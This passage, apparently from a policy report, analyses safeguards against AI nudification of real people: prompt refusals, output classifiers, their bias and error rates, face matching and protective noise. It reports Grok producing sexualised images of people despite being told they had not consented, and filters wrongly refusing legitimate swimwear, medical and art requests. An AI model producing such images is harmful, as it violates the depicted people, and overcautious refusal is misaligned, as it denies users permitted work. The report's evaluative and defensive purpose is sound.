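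Posting a photograph publicly is not consent to have strangers edit it. In July 2026, Meta released an image model called Muse Image. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The person was not notified and had to opt out to prevent it. The advocacy group Public Citizen called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta withdrew the feature after objections, especially from celebrities, according to Open Magazine's *New Muse, Old Habits*. Evidence of consent has to come from the person depicted, for example through a check that matches a face to an account holder.

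### What developers have measured

OpenAI's April card gives separate figures for the check on the prompt. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce many kinds of forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones, and ran them through the generator. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and its consensus was that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of those 685 the prompt check would have stopped.

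| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Of these, stopped by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Missed by the prompt check | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 5.0% | 3.5% |

OpenAI's results include more pictures from thinking mode because it ran the same prompts more than once to collect enough failures. The prompt check's recall was much lower in thinking mode. The assistant had already turned many bad requests into harmless ones, and the wording of those that remained probably gave the fewest signs of what was wrong with them. The lower recall does not mean that thinking mode was more dangerous, because the forbidden pictures that the check missed were a smaller share of all the pictures generated in that mode.

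The check on the finished image would have caught most of what the prompt check missed, but in ordinary mode the prompt check stopped 60 forbidden pictures that the image check would have let through.

The September card separates sexual prompts from other kinds, but its results combine refusals with the later check on the image. The share of sexual prompts that led to a forbidden picture a user would have seen was 0.52% for Sunburst (the larger of the two new models), 1.04% for Flare (the smaller) and 2.07% for Images 2.0. All the published percentages for sexual prompts fit a set of 193 prompts, in which one, two and four forbidden pictures got through. These counts are too small to establish an improvement, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. With one failure in 193, the true rate for prompts like these could be nearly 3%.

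These figures also don't show how often someone could undress a real person in an image. OpenAI groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures and attempts to trick the model. The new models' rates of forbidden pictures in that category were 1.64% and 1.53%, but the card does not break them down. Both cards used fixed lists of prompts, whereas a determined user can adapt after each refusal. The figures are also one version old, because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for Images 2.6, which came out in November.

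Google has released less information about refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and the card for the Flash-Lite model both prohibit sexually explicit content and mention safety filtering, but neither gives a refusal rate. The Flash-Lite card compares the model's picture quality with that of eight others and includes margins of error. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the card for a video generator, mentions "advanced production filters" but gives no rate for them.

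### The Reuters test

After X announced its restrictions, Reuters reporters tested Grok and told it that the people pictured did not consent. These were among the easiest abusive requests to recognise, because a filter did not have to infer anything from the photographs.

LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, a reprint of the Reuters article, also reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts (67%) in a second round on 27 and 28 January, down from 45 of 55 (82%) in the first. The fall of about 14 percentage points could be chance, since it is about 1.6 times its standard error.

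In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the picture would be used to degrade the person. Such warnings often failed, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of warned requests that Grok refused.

The security company Malwarebytes reports that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts and warned the reporters against making nonconsensual content. Refusing these requests was therefore technically possible in January 2026. The comparison is less informative about requests that do not mention consent, which are probably far more common and are harder to judge.

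xAI already had a written policy, which according to IBTimes UK prohibited using its image tool for causing harm or "engaging in abusive activity". Researchers told Wired that filters xAI had introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users complained on forums about tighter moderation. The researchers' impression is not a measurement, but it suggests that stricter refusals reduced the abuse.

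### The cost of refusing too much

A system that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that contains only forbidden requests. OpenAI (2025) also tested for wrongful refusals in its system card for GPT-4o's image generator. It turned thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards into an automatic test. The test measured separately whether the system produced forbidden output and whether it refused when it should have complied. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no over-refusal rate.

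Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the model underneath Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, reports a change of −10.4% in "unjustified refusals" compared with an earlier model. It doesn't give the earlier model's rate, so the new rate cannot be calculated, and the measure is not specific to image generation.

Users' complaints give some idea of which requests the filters wrongly block. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user wrote that the filter had flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another could no longer use the generator for swimwear and lingerie advertising. A contributor to *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro* reported that Google's system had blocked sleepwear, and another was building a tool that let customers try on clothes on their own pictures. In *False Positive in Image Safety Filters*, an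 artist complained that they could not combine family portraits with landscapes.

People rarely post on a forum when a filter works, so these threads are not evidence of how common the mistakes are. The cause of a rejection is also sometimes unclear. A developer who complained in *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had been blocked by the check on the finished image, not by a refusal of the request. The developer said ChatGPT accepted requests similar to those that OpenAI's interface for programmers rejected.

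Refusals can also block other legitimate requests. A clinic may need an illustration for a leaflet on breast examination, and a surgeon may want to show a patient what a scar could look like. An art teacher may want a nude figure for a drawing class. A woman may want to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it. Each refusal would cause inconvenience or a lost sale, and some users would also feel accused of wrongdoing.

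Image generators handle so many requests that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a total of 4 billion images a week across its products. Suppose, for illustration, that each image corresponds to one request and that one request in 10,000 is abusive. A filter with the 77.2% recall of OpenAI's prompt check would then miss about 91,000 of the 400,000 abusive requests each week. If it also wrongly refused 0.1% of the permitted requests, it would turn away about 4 million of them, and only about 7% of its refusals would be correct.

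The same filter is right more often when it refuses a request on a network where abuse is common. If 3% of requests were abusive, roughly the share in the Delft sample, 96% of its refusals would be correct. A built-in generator with a record of abuse can therefore use a stricter filter than a general-purpose tool, while wrongly refusing fewer innocent requests for each abusive picture it prevents.

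The filter should be stricter the more harmful an abusive picture is compared with a wrongful refusal. Let *p* be the probability that a request is abusive, *m* the harm of fulfilling an abusive request and *c* the harm of refusing a legitimate one. Fulfilling the request has an expected harm of *pm*, and refusing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*c*, so refusing is better when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *m*). If one abusive picture is as bad as 99 wrongful refusals, the system should refuse whenever the chance of abuse is above 1%. If automatic public posting doubles the harm of an abusive picture, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

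People will disagree about the ratio, but the formula shows why a platform should not use one threshold for every request. Wrongly refusing a colour correction may annoy users as much as wrongly refusing a lingerie edit, but requests for lingerie edits are far more likely to be abusive. The platform can therefore refuse doubtful lingerie edits while allowing nearly all colour corrections.

### Whether to allow adult content

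A platform could avoid many of these judgements by refusing all sexual content. One argument against a blanket ban is that sexual pictures are not harmful in themselves, since an adult who makes explicit pictures of an invented adult has not violated anyone's consent. A ban would also miss much of the abuse, as Grok's bikini pictures showed, and would exclude artists and adults who want lawful erotic material. On this view, a platform should focus on identifying real people.

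The main argument for a blanket ban on explicit pictures is that it limits the harm when a check fails. If the generator wrongly treats a real person as fictional, the worst result is a suggestive picture of that person rather than a pornographic one. A ban also simplifies enforcement, since any nude picture breaks the rules and the system doesn't have to determine who is in it. Developers can support the ban by removing explicit material from the training data, which makes it harder for the model to draw such pictures.

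The system also has to judge age, and because an invented person has no date of birth, it can only go by appearance. A generator that permits adult content has to make this judgement for every sexual picture, and each time it wrongly classes someone as an adult, it produces a sexual image of an apparent child. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding pictures and videos from xAI's tool, Grok Imagine, of people it suspected were minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

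xAI's own experience gives some support to the ban. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) describes how Grok Imagine launched with a mode for sexual content. It generally let users depict real people and celebrities, apparently with some additional restrictions. By January, AI Forensics had found that people were using Grok's app and website to make far more explicit pictures than those on X. However, Grok also complied when reporters explicitly said that there was no consent, so its safeguards were weak in general. One badly protected product cannot show that a careful company would fail in the same way.

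The disagreement is mainly about whether a system can reliably tell real people from invented ones. A platform can make that easier by allowing sexual pictures only from text requests without a photograph. A model usually cannot draw a private individual from a name alone, so this protects most people who are not famous. The model may have learned celebrities' faces in training, so the system would have to refuse requests that name or recognisably describe them. The platform could also keep these pictures out of public replies, so that a mistake would not immediately reach an audience.

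This arrangement would still block an adult's request for a sexual picture of herself, since she would have to supply a photograph. Allowing such requests safely would require proof that she is the person in the photograph, and many people may not want to give a social network that proof for this purpose.

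## Checking the finished image before it is posted

An output classifier examines the generated picture, so it doesn't have to predict the result from the request. It can catch a sexualised picture regardless of the wording or number of edits that produced it. It is also the last check before the picture appears as a public reply.

Image editors need this check because they tend to allow or refuse a request based on its wording. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested several editing services with safe and unsafe photographs and instructions. When the instruction was unsafe, the share of edits that Google's and OpenAI's systems allowed differed by less than half a percentage point between safe and unsafe photographs. All the services prohibited unsafe sexual images, but they allowed 14.8% to 38.1% of the edits that started from one.

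### Nudity detectors and vision-language models

The older and cheaper classifiers look for nudity. Some score the picture as a whole, including one from the company FalconsAI that Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) used in *From Celebrities to Anyone* to sort pictures from the forum 4chan. Its developers fine-tuned a neural network on about 80,000 images to separate explicit pictures from normal ones. Other classifiers, such as the commonly used NudeNet, find individual body parts and give each one a label and a confidence score.

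The safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, turns each generated picture into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to 17 others, each representing an unsafe concept written as text. If it is too close to any of them, the checker replaces the picture with a black one. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) note in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* that the checker's makers have not revealed the 17 concepts.

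These detectors receive only the finished picture, but a vision-language model accepts both pictures and text. An operator can give it the written policy, the original photograph, the request and the result, and ask whether the edit sexualised the person.

Comparing the finished image with the original photograph can reveal that an edit removed clothing. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) calculates skin exposure as *B* / (*B* + *F* + *C* + *H*), where *B*, *F*, *C* and *H* are the areas of body skin, face, clothing and hair in the picture. For example, an edit might raise the score of a photograph of a woman in office clothes from 0.10 to 0.55, while a swimmer's photograph might score 0.60 both before and after someone changes the background. The swimmer's picture would look more suspicious if only the finished images were checked, even though only the first edit removed clothing.

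Vision-language models can also, in principle, apply a new rule without retraining, but in practice they often fail to adjust. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) paired 265 images with an average of 7.55 written policies each, so that the correct answer for the same image depended on the policy, and found that existing models were unreliable when the policy changed. Both that project and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained models to follow whichever policy they receive. A network that tightens its rules during a scandal, as X did, can't assume that a new instruction will be enough.

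### How a score becomes a decision

Like the text classifiers that check requests, an image detector usually returns a score, and the system blocks the image when the score passes the operator's threshold. Two of the three detectors that Leu and colleagues audited used a threshold of 0.7.

The made-up figures below show how moving one detector's threshold changes its results on 100 abusive pictures and 10,000 permitted ones.

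| Threshold | Abusive pictures blocked | Permitted pictures blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 800 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 200 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 71% |

No row is best for every purpose. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on stopping generators from drawing things such as nudity, set NudeNet's threshold at 0.8, above the default, to offset the detector's high false positive rate at lower settings. Researchers who count nude pictures want few false alarms, but a network that publishes every result immediately has reason to accept more. Scores from different detectors mean different things, so an operator can't copy a threshold from one detector to another.

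### Sexualised pictures without nudity

One of the detectors in the audit by Leu and colleagues scores each picture in five categories: "sexy", "neutral", "porn", "hentai" and "drawings". It flags a picture only if the "porn" score exceeds 0.7, so a picture it confidently labels "sexy" passes. Acting only on the "porn" score would also have let through most of what people made with Grok.

An operator could instead block the milder category. Freepik, a stock-image company, offers a detector that sorts pictures into neutral, low, medium and high, so blocking could start at "low". That would also block ordinary holiday and sports photographs, and it would still miss many edits that leave the amount of bare skin unchanged. Fontana and colleagues found that 14.7% of the abusive conversations in the Delft sample involved changing the material or transparency of clothing, and 10.3% involved enlarging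 a part of the body.

People also judge the same conversation differently. The three Delft researchers' kappa, a score for agreement beyond chance, was 0.725 on whether the user had made an intimate request and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied. If about a third of the 200 conversations were abusive, as the detector's results imply, a kappa of 0.725 means that two researchers would have agreed about 88% of the time, and all three would have agreed on all but about 36 conversations. Some disagreements came from missing pictures or too little context, which a platform could fix because it has the whole thread. Others came from different views of what is intimate, which more data would not settle.

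Agreement was lower (kappa 0.47) in *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test set of 12,932 images that people sorted into safe, unsafe or not applicable. The images covered eleven categories, including hate and deception, so the figure is weak evidence of how well people agree on sexual images alone.

This disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure a classifier's accuracy. If labellers split on a sixth of the cases, a one-point difference between two classifiers may reflect only who did the labelling. Developers could report errors separately for the pictures on which all the labellers agreed, since those errors are plainly the classifier's mistakes, while errors on the other pictures may reflect disagreement about the policy.

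### Recalculating the Delft detector's recall

Fontana and colleagues published enough figures for others to check their detector, which had a precision of 58% and a false positive rate of about 2.3%.

Its recall is much less certain. On a sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, recall was 98.5% for detecting a request and 98.3% for detecting that Grok had complied. Each figure is consistent with a single miss, alongside about 66 correct detections for requests and about 58 for compliance. The compliance count also matches the 58% of flags that the reviewer later confirmed. Two misses would require more correct detections than 100 flagged conversations could plausibly contain.

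Fontana and colleagues concluded that missed cases were probably few. Reweighting their sample to match the full set gives an estimate they did not publish. Any missed case must come from the unflagged half of the sample, so one miss suggests that about 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were abusive.

| | Abusive | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,526 | 1,117 | 2,643 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 474 | 46,924 | 47,398 |
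| Total (estimated) | 2,000 | 48,041 | 50,041 |

On this estimate, the detector found 1,526 of about 2,000 cases, a recall of 76%. The estimated share of Grok's pictures that were abusive would rise from 3.05% to about 4%.

One miss in 100 is weak evidence, though. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which means between 12 and 2,580 missed cases and a recall between 37% and 99%. The miss might not be a full case, because a conversation counted only if the user made an intimate request and Grok complied, and the model may have been wrong about just one of these. The figures are consistent with the researchers' conclusion, but also with the detector having missed more cases than it found.

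Checking more unflagged conversations would narrow the range for recall. If the researchers reviewed 2,000 and found 20 abusive ones, recall would be between about 68% and 84%. Reviewers would see few disturbing pictures, since about 99% of the conversations would be harmless. Any platform that reports its detector's recall needs the same kind of sample.

### Error rates of open classifiers

*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) tested several freely available classifiers on the 1,054 images in UnsafeBench's sexual category, 683 of which were unsafe. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the paper's published recall and precision.

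| Classifier | Type | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI | Whole image | 41% | 91% | 7% | 7 ms |
| Freepik | Whole image | 76% | 87% | 21% | 16 ms |
| NudeNet | Body parts | 78% | 74% | 51% | 35 ms |
| LlavaGuard | Vision-language | 83% | 86% | 25% | 4,138 ms |
| ShieldGemma-2 | Vision-language | 94% | 65% | About 90% | 1,136 ms |

ShieldGemma-2, Google's model for checking images, caught the largest share of the unsafe images because it flagged nearly everything. The figures in the precision column are inflated for all five models because two-thirds of the test images were unsafe. If only 3% of images were abusive, as in the Delft sample, Freepik's precision would fall from 87% to about 10%.

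That may be too pessimistic, because the safe images in this test were probably harder to classify than most. On photographs that contained no people, every classifier was right about 99% of the time. A network's permitted pictures fall between these extremes in difficulty, so the network can't estimate its own false positive rate from either test.

Panchal and colleagues tested their own product against competing models, and it came first in overall accuracy. They used the other models' default settings, and settings affect the results. They measured an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.7% for ShieldGemma-2, while its developers had reported 64.2% on the same category.

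Classifiers also perform differently on real and AI-made pictures. In *UnsafeBench*, the F1 of Stable Diffusion's checker on sexual images fell from 0.833 for real pictures to 0.727 for AI-made ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. A classifier trained only on AI-made images did better on AI-made pictures (0.815) than on real ones (0.692). Many of the missed AI-made pictures showed nudity in an artistic style or were grids of several small images. Nudification usually aims for a realistic photograph, so the lower scores on AI-made pictures may overstate the problem for a built-in editor.

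Obvious nudity can also get through. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on images chosen because they showed clear nudity. The detector missed 21% and 25% of the nudity in two sets of real images, but 12% in a set of generated images, probably because the generated images were simpler.

Software that tells AI-made pictures from real ones adds little against nudification, because most of an undressed photograph, including the face and background, is real. Cui and colleagues trained a separate detector for such edits, which found 2,363 pictures that a commercial AI-image detector had classified as real. It made no errors on the undressed pictures in its validation set, but that set had only 42 images in total, so a miss rate of 10% would be easy to overlook. A network needs this kind of detector for uploads made with other tools, but not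 for its own generator's pictures, whose origin it already knows.

### Errors by gender, skin tone and age

Leu and colleagues ran three detectors on more than 11,000 web photographs, none of them explicit, so every flag was a mistake. People had already labelled the apparent gender, skin tone and age of those pictured. The table gives the share of photographs in each group that the detectors flagged.

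| Group | Detector trained on web images (LAION) | Stable Diffusion's checker | Five-category detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 18.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Men | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Lighter skin | 8.4% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Darker skin | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Children up to 14 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 12.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Aged 30 to 64 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

The first detector was 28 times as likely to flag a photograph of women as one of men. Many of the women in the flagged photographs were eating, playing sports or posing. The gap was smaller in a second collection, where the detector flagged 5.1% of photographs of women and 0.8% of those of men. Maps of the pixels behind each decision showed that this detector relied heavily on women's faces, in one case ignoring a less clothed man beside the woman. Many of the wrongly flagged children were babies in nappies or without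 clothes. Stable Diffusion's checker also flagged sausages and doughnuts.

The audit did not sort the photographs by clothing, although the maps suggested that bare skin mattered. It also did not measure how many explicit images the detectors missed, because the researchers had no reliable set of such images and had ethical concerns about collecting one. The lower rates of false flags for darker-skinned people are therefore not necessarily good news, since a detector that generally gives their pictures lower scores will also miss more of the abusive ones. Checking for this would require a test with abusive pictures of both groups.

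These errors matter more on a network that checks every generated picture. Women are the main targets of the abuse and would also have the most trouble making innocent edits to their own photos. Wrong scores can affect ordinary posts too. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that commercial algorithms rated women's pictures as more "racy" than men's, and that social networks appeared to use such ratings to limit how far pictures spread.

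Vision-language models don't reliably fix the bias. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) tested them on photographs from the same collection. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two removed more pictures of women. Models that explained their reasoning were not consistently fairer, although the explanations made it easier to see why a model had removed a picture.

### What developers report about output blocking

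Few companies publish how well the classifiers in their own products work, but OpenAI does so in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). OpenAI checks the finished image with a vision-language model that it trained to reason about its policies. It tested this model on the same forbidden pictures as its prompt check. The model caught 598 of 685 (87.3%) in the ordinary mode and 357 of 464 (76.9%) in thinking mode.

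The image check was slightly less effective on the forbidden pictures that would have reached it in the live product. In the ordinary mode, the prompt check missed 156 forbidden pictures, and the image check caught 129 of them, or 83%. The prompt check would have refused the requests for the rest, so those pictures would never have been made.

The September card for Images 2.5 gives separate results for sexual prompts, but only for all the checks combined. For the larger model, OpenAI found that its safeguards blocked 89.1% of these prompts and that 10.4% led to a safe picture. Across all categories, the safeguards blocked only 21.9% of prompts and 77.0% led to a safe picture, so the outcome depended much more on the filters for sexual prompts than for prompts overall.

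Neither card gives a false positive rate for the image check, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many permitted pictures it blocked to reach 87.3%.

### Delay, cost and human review

Speed is a weak reason for a network to skip the better classifiers. Panchal and colleagues ran each model on a single consumer graphics card, one image at a time. At the speeds they measured, one card could check about 5.6 million pictures a day with Freepik's detector or about 21,000 with LlavaGuard. Grok's account averaged about 490,000 pictures a day at the peak of the surge, so about 24 cards could have run LlavaGuard on all of them. The LlavaGuard check would add about four seconds to a user's wait for a picture.

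A service producing 4 billion images a week, the volume OpenAI reports, would need about 27,000 cards to check them with LlavaGuard, although processing images in batches would reduce that. A five-second clip from the open video generator Wan has 81 frames, and LlavaGuard would need more than five minutes to check them all. OpenAI uses classifiers to check frames from its video generator Sora 2, along with audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scenes.

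Operators often save money by running a fast detector on every picture and a slower model only on those the detector flags or finds doubtful. The system that Panchal and colleagues built takes 12 milliseconds for the first stage and 120 for both. If the first stage checks for nudity, it will pass many pictures of clothed but sexualised people with high confidence, and the slower model will never receive them. A generator built into a social network could also select pictures by their source, sending every edit of someone else's photograph to the slower model even if the first stage finds no nudity.

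Another approach is to check the picture before it is finished. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) describes a detector that works while a diffusion model is still removing noise. An operator could then stop generation early and save the computation the remaining steps would use.

Human reviewers can correct a classifier's mistakes, but they can't keep up with instant posting. The Delft detector flagged 5.3% of conversations. At that rate, a network that made 500,000 pictures a day would have about 26,500 to review. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 220 hours, or 28 people working eight-hour shifts, and each flagged picture would have to wait for a reviewer before it could appear.

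Reviewing sexual images also harms the reviewers. Leu and colleagues cite research linking the inspection of large numbers of such images to poorer mental health. For the person pictured, each reviewer is another stranger looking at the image, and the reviewer still can't tell whether she consented.

A network can reduce all of this by withholding doubtful pictures automatically and reviewing only those whose requesters appeal. People who wanted an innocent edit could still get it by appealing, and reviewers would see far fewer pictures. But some users who are wrongly blocked won't bother to appeal, and if the classifier resembles those in the audit, more of them will be women.

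## Protecting a person's likeness

Likeness protection depends on who is in a picture, unlike refusals and output classifiers, which depend on what the picture shows. Platforms can use blocklists, consent features, face matching and settings that stop other people from editing a photograph. People can also add protective noise to a photograph before they post it.

### Blocklists of public figures

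A blocklist is a list of people the generator may not depict. The system searches the request for their names, and it can also compare faces in the attached photograph or the finished picture with reference photographs of them. Name matching alone does little against nudification, because a user who attaches a photograph doesn't have to name the person in it.

In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published on 30 September, OpenAI promised "measures to block depictions of public figures" in Sora, an app that combined a video generator with a social feed. Users nevertheless made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced stronger protections in a joint statement with Cranston, his union and several talent agencies. NPR's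 *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted on videos of famous people only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

Cranston had organisations that could negotiate with OpenAI, but a student whose classmates make a fake nude from her photograph usually doesn't. A blocklist also protects only people whose name or reference photograph someone has added, so it misses private individuals like those in the Delft sample.

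### Consent to use a likeness

Sora also let people permit the use of their likeness through a feature called "characters" (earlier, "cameo"). A user recorded their face and voice and chose who could put them in videos. They could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that included their character, including other users' unpublished drafts.

A feature that lets people enrol their faces has to confirm that the faces are their own. Otherwise an abuser could enrol a victim's face and give himself permission to use it. A liveness check requires the person at the camera to do something an existing photograph can't reproduce, such as turn their head or read out random numbers. It can wrongly reject someone because of poor light, or accept a convincing synthetic video.

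Sora required weaker proof of consent for photographs of other people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that users could upload pictures of friends and family after stating that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI limited these videos more strictly than videos of characters, and was stricter still when the photograph showed a child or someone who looked young. An image editor could likewise allow fewer changes when the proof of consent is weaker.

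OpenAI's launch statement contains no figures on how often users enrolled someone else's face or obtained a video of someone who hadn't agreed. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would end Sora, and the app has been unavailable since 26 April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) attributes the decision to an effort to simplify the company's products, so the closure is not evidence that the consent feature failed.

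### Matching faces against enrolled people

Face matching software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and treats two faces as belonging to the same person if their templates are similar enough. It works well against nudification because the edit leaves the face unchanged. A built-in generator could check the source photograph for a match and block the request before making an image.

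YouTube's likeness detection searches each newly uploaded video once for the faces of people who have signed up. It shows them possible matches, and they can ask YouTube to remove a video. The feature was originally only for channels in the YouTube Partner Program (PPC Land, *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*). In March 2026 YouTube extended it to some politicians, officials and journalists (Axios, *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). It later added entertainers and then all adult creators. Android Authority reports that there is effectively no strict test of who counts as a creator, so a private adult could probably get the protection by opening a channel.

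To sign up, a person provides a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. YouTube keeps the video, the person's legal name and the face template for up to three years after their last sign-in, and deletes them if the person opts out. The software also scans everyone else in each video, including children, but YouTube discards those scans and says it cannot use them to identify anyone.

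The system sometimes flags genuine footage of an enrolled person and sometimes misses a fake, but YouTube doesn't give a rate for either mistake. Even a correct match doesn't guarantee removal, since YouTube makes exceptions for parody and satire, according to its *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. The only available result is that the number of removals has been "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. Harmful fakes of enrolled people may be rare, the software may miss many of them, or people may decide that most matches are harmless. YouTube could test whether the software misses many fakes by asking volunteers to enrol and then upload AI-edited videos of themselves. If the software found all of 300 such videos, YouTube could be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than about 1% of similar ones.

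In October 2024, Meta began a face-matching trial that compared the Facebook profile photographs of about 50,000 public figures with pictures in suspected scam advertisements, according to Kaye and Paul's *Facebook owner Meta restarts facial recognition tech in 'celeb-bait' crackdown*. Meta already had the profile photographs, so nobody had to submit a new one. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024, since updated) puts the number of public figures covered at nearly 500,000. It says that user reports of celebrity scam advertisements, as a share of all advertisements shown, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. Meta had also introduced several other measures, so face matching may account for only part of the drop. The company also reports that wider use of face matching more than doubled the number of these advertisements it caught in testing.

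Meta's figures suggest that face matching can work on a large scale, but for a narrower task than protecting people from nudification. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* describes a tool against fraud and impersonation of well-known people, which isn't meant to address sexual pictures of private individuals.

#### Why a long list causes false matches

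Matching becomes less reliable as more people enrol. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *q*, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of falsely matching a face to at least one of *N* enrolled people is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* at one in a million and *N* at 500,000, about the number of public figures Meta covers, the chance is 39%. At that rate, a generator that made 500,000 innocent pictures of people a day would wrongly match about 197,000 of them to someone enrolled.

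The company could require a closer match, but the software would then miss more of the people it is supposed to protect. The company could also compare fewer pictures. Meta does this by checking only suspected scam advertisements, and a generator could check only sexualised requests. If those requests produced 3% of the 500,000 pictures, false matches would fall to about 5,900 a day.

### A switch on the photograph

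X's approach doesn't require face data. In March 2026 users noticed a new option in the iOS app's upload menu that blocks Grok from modifying a photograph. X and xAI did not announce it, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. *You can now stop Grok from editing your photos on X* (Gülen, 2026) links it to pressure from regulators in the EU and the UK. The option appeared about eleven weeks after users began complaining that they could not opt out of the edit button. Some had suggested posting photographs as GIFs, which didn't show the button, although PetaPixel noted that this lowered their quality.

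Weatherbed, in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, found that X's setting blocks only requests that tag the Grok account in a post. It doesn't cover Grok's other editing tools, including the separate app. Only the person who uploads a photo can turn the setting on, so it isn't available to someone who appears in a friend's picture or whose photo a stranger has taken from another site.

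X would protect more people by banning edits of other people's photographs by default than by requiring people to opt out. Those who enjoy seeing others remix their pictures could turn editing on, and potential victims would no longer have to find a menu option.

### Who has to enrol

The four measures protect different groups, and none covers everyone who might appear in a photograph.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What the company needs | Published results |
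|---|---|---|---|
| Sora characters (closed) | Users who recorded themselves | Face and voice | No failure rates in the launch statement |
| YouTube likeness detection | Adult creators who sign up | ID, legal name, face video and template | Removals "very small" |
| Meta's face matching | Nearly 500,000 public figures | Profile photographs | Reports of celebrity scam advertisements down 22%, with other measures also in use |
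| X's switch | People who turn it on when uploading | A setting on the photograph | None; X did not announce the switch |

Private individuals could use YouTube's tool, but first they would have to know about it and think they were at risk. Many people learn they are targets only when a picture appears. YouTube also doesn't let anyone under 18 use the tool, and lowering the age limit would mean collecting face data from children.

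Enrolment also puts privacy at risk. A person can't replace their face as they could a stolen password, and a template linked to a legal name could help a thief or stalker identify them elsewhere. Meta shut down an earlier face recognition system on Facebook after objections from privacy advocates and regulators, three years before it began the scam trial. Someone who wanted X to recognise and protect her face would have to give her biometric data to the company whose tool had sexualised other women. She may reasonably refuse, and she shouldn't lose protection for doing so.

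A platform could instead require people who want sexualised edits to enrol. It would refuse to sexualise any photograph of a real person unless every face in it matched the requester, who would first have passed a liveness check and proved their age. This would protect people who had never heard of the network. The software would also compare each face with only one enrolled person, so the error rate would stay at one in a million.

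This method also has weaknesses. A sibling might pass as the person in the photograph, and if the face is hidden, the system would have nothing to match and should refuse. The platform would hold a list of people who make sexual pictures of themselves, which could attract blackmailers. It could reduce that risk by deleting the face data after each check, but users would then have to repeat the check every time. A match would establish consent only to making the picture, so publishing it should require a separate decision.

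### How protective noise works

The measures described so far depend on the company being willing to cooperate. Protective noise is meant to work even when someone edits an image with a tool whose operator does nothing to prevent abuse.

A digital photograph, *x*, is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255 for each colour in each pixel. Protective noise, *δ*, raises or lowers each number by at most a small amount, *ε*, so that people barely notice the change. The protected version is *x* + *δ*. Many researchers set *ε* at 16 steps out of 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136.

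To choose the changes, the software runs the photograph through an editing model and calculates whether raising or lowering each number would make the edit worse. It moves every number a tiny step in the more disruptive direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the maximum, and repeats this hundreds of times. The calculation requires a copy of the model. Anyone can download an open model such as Stable Diffusion, but outsiders don't have copies of Grok or ChatGPT's image generator.

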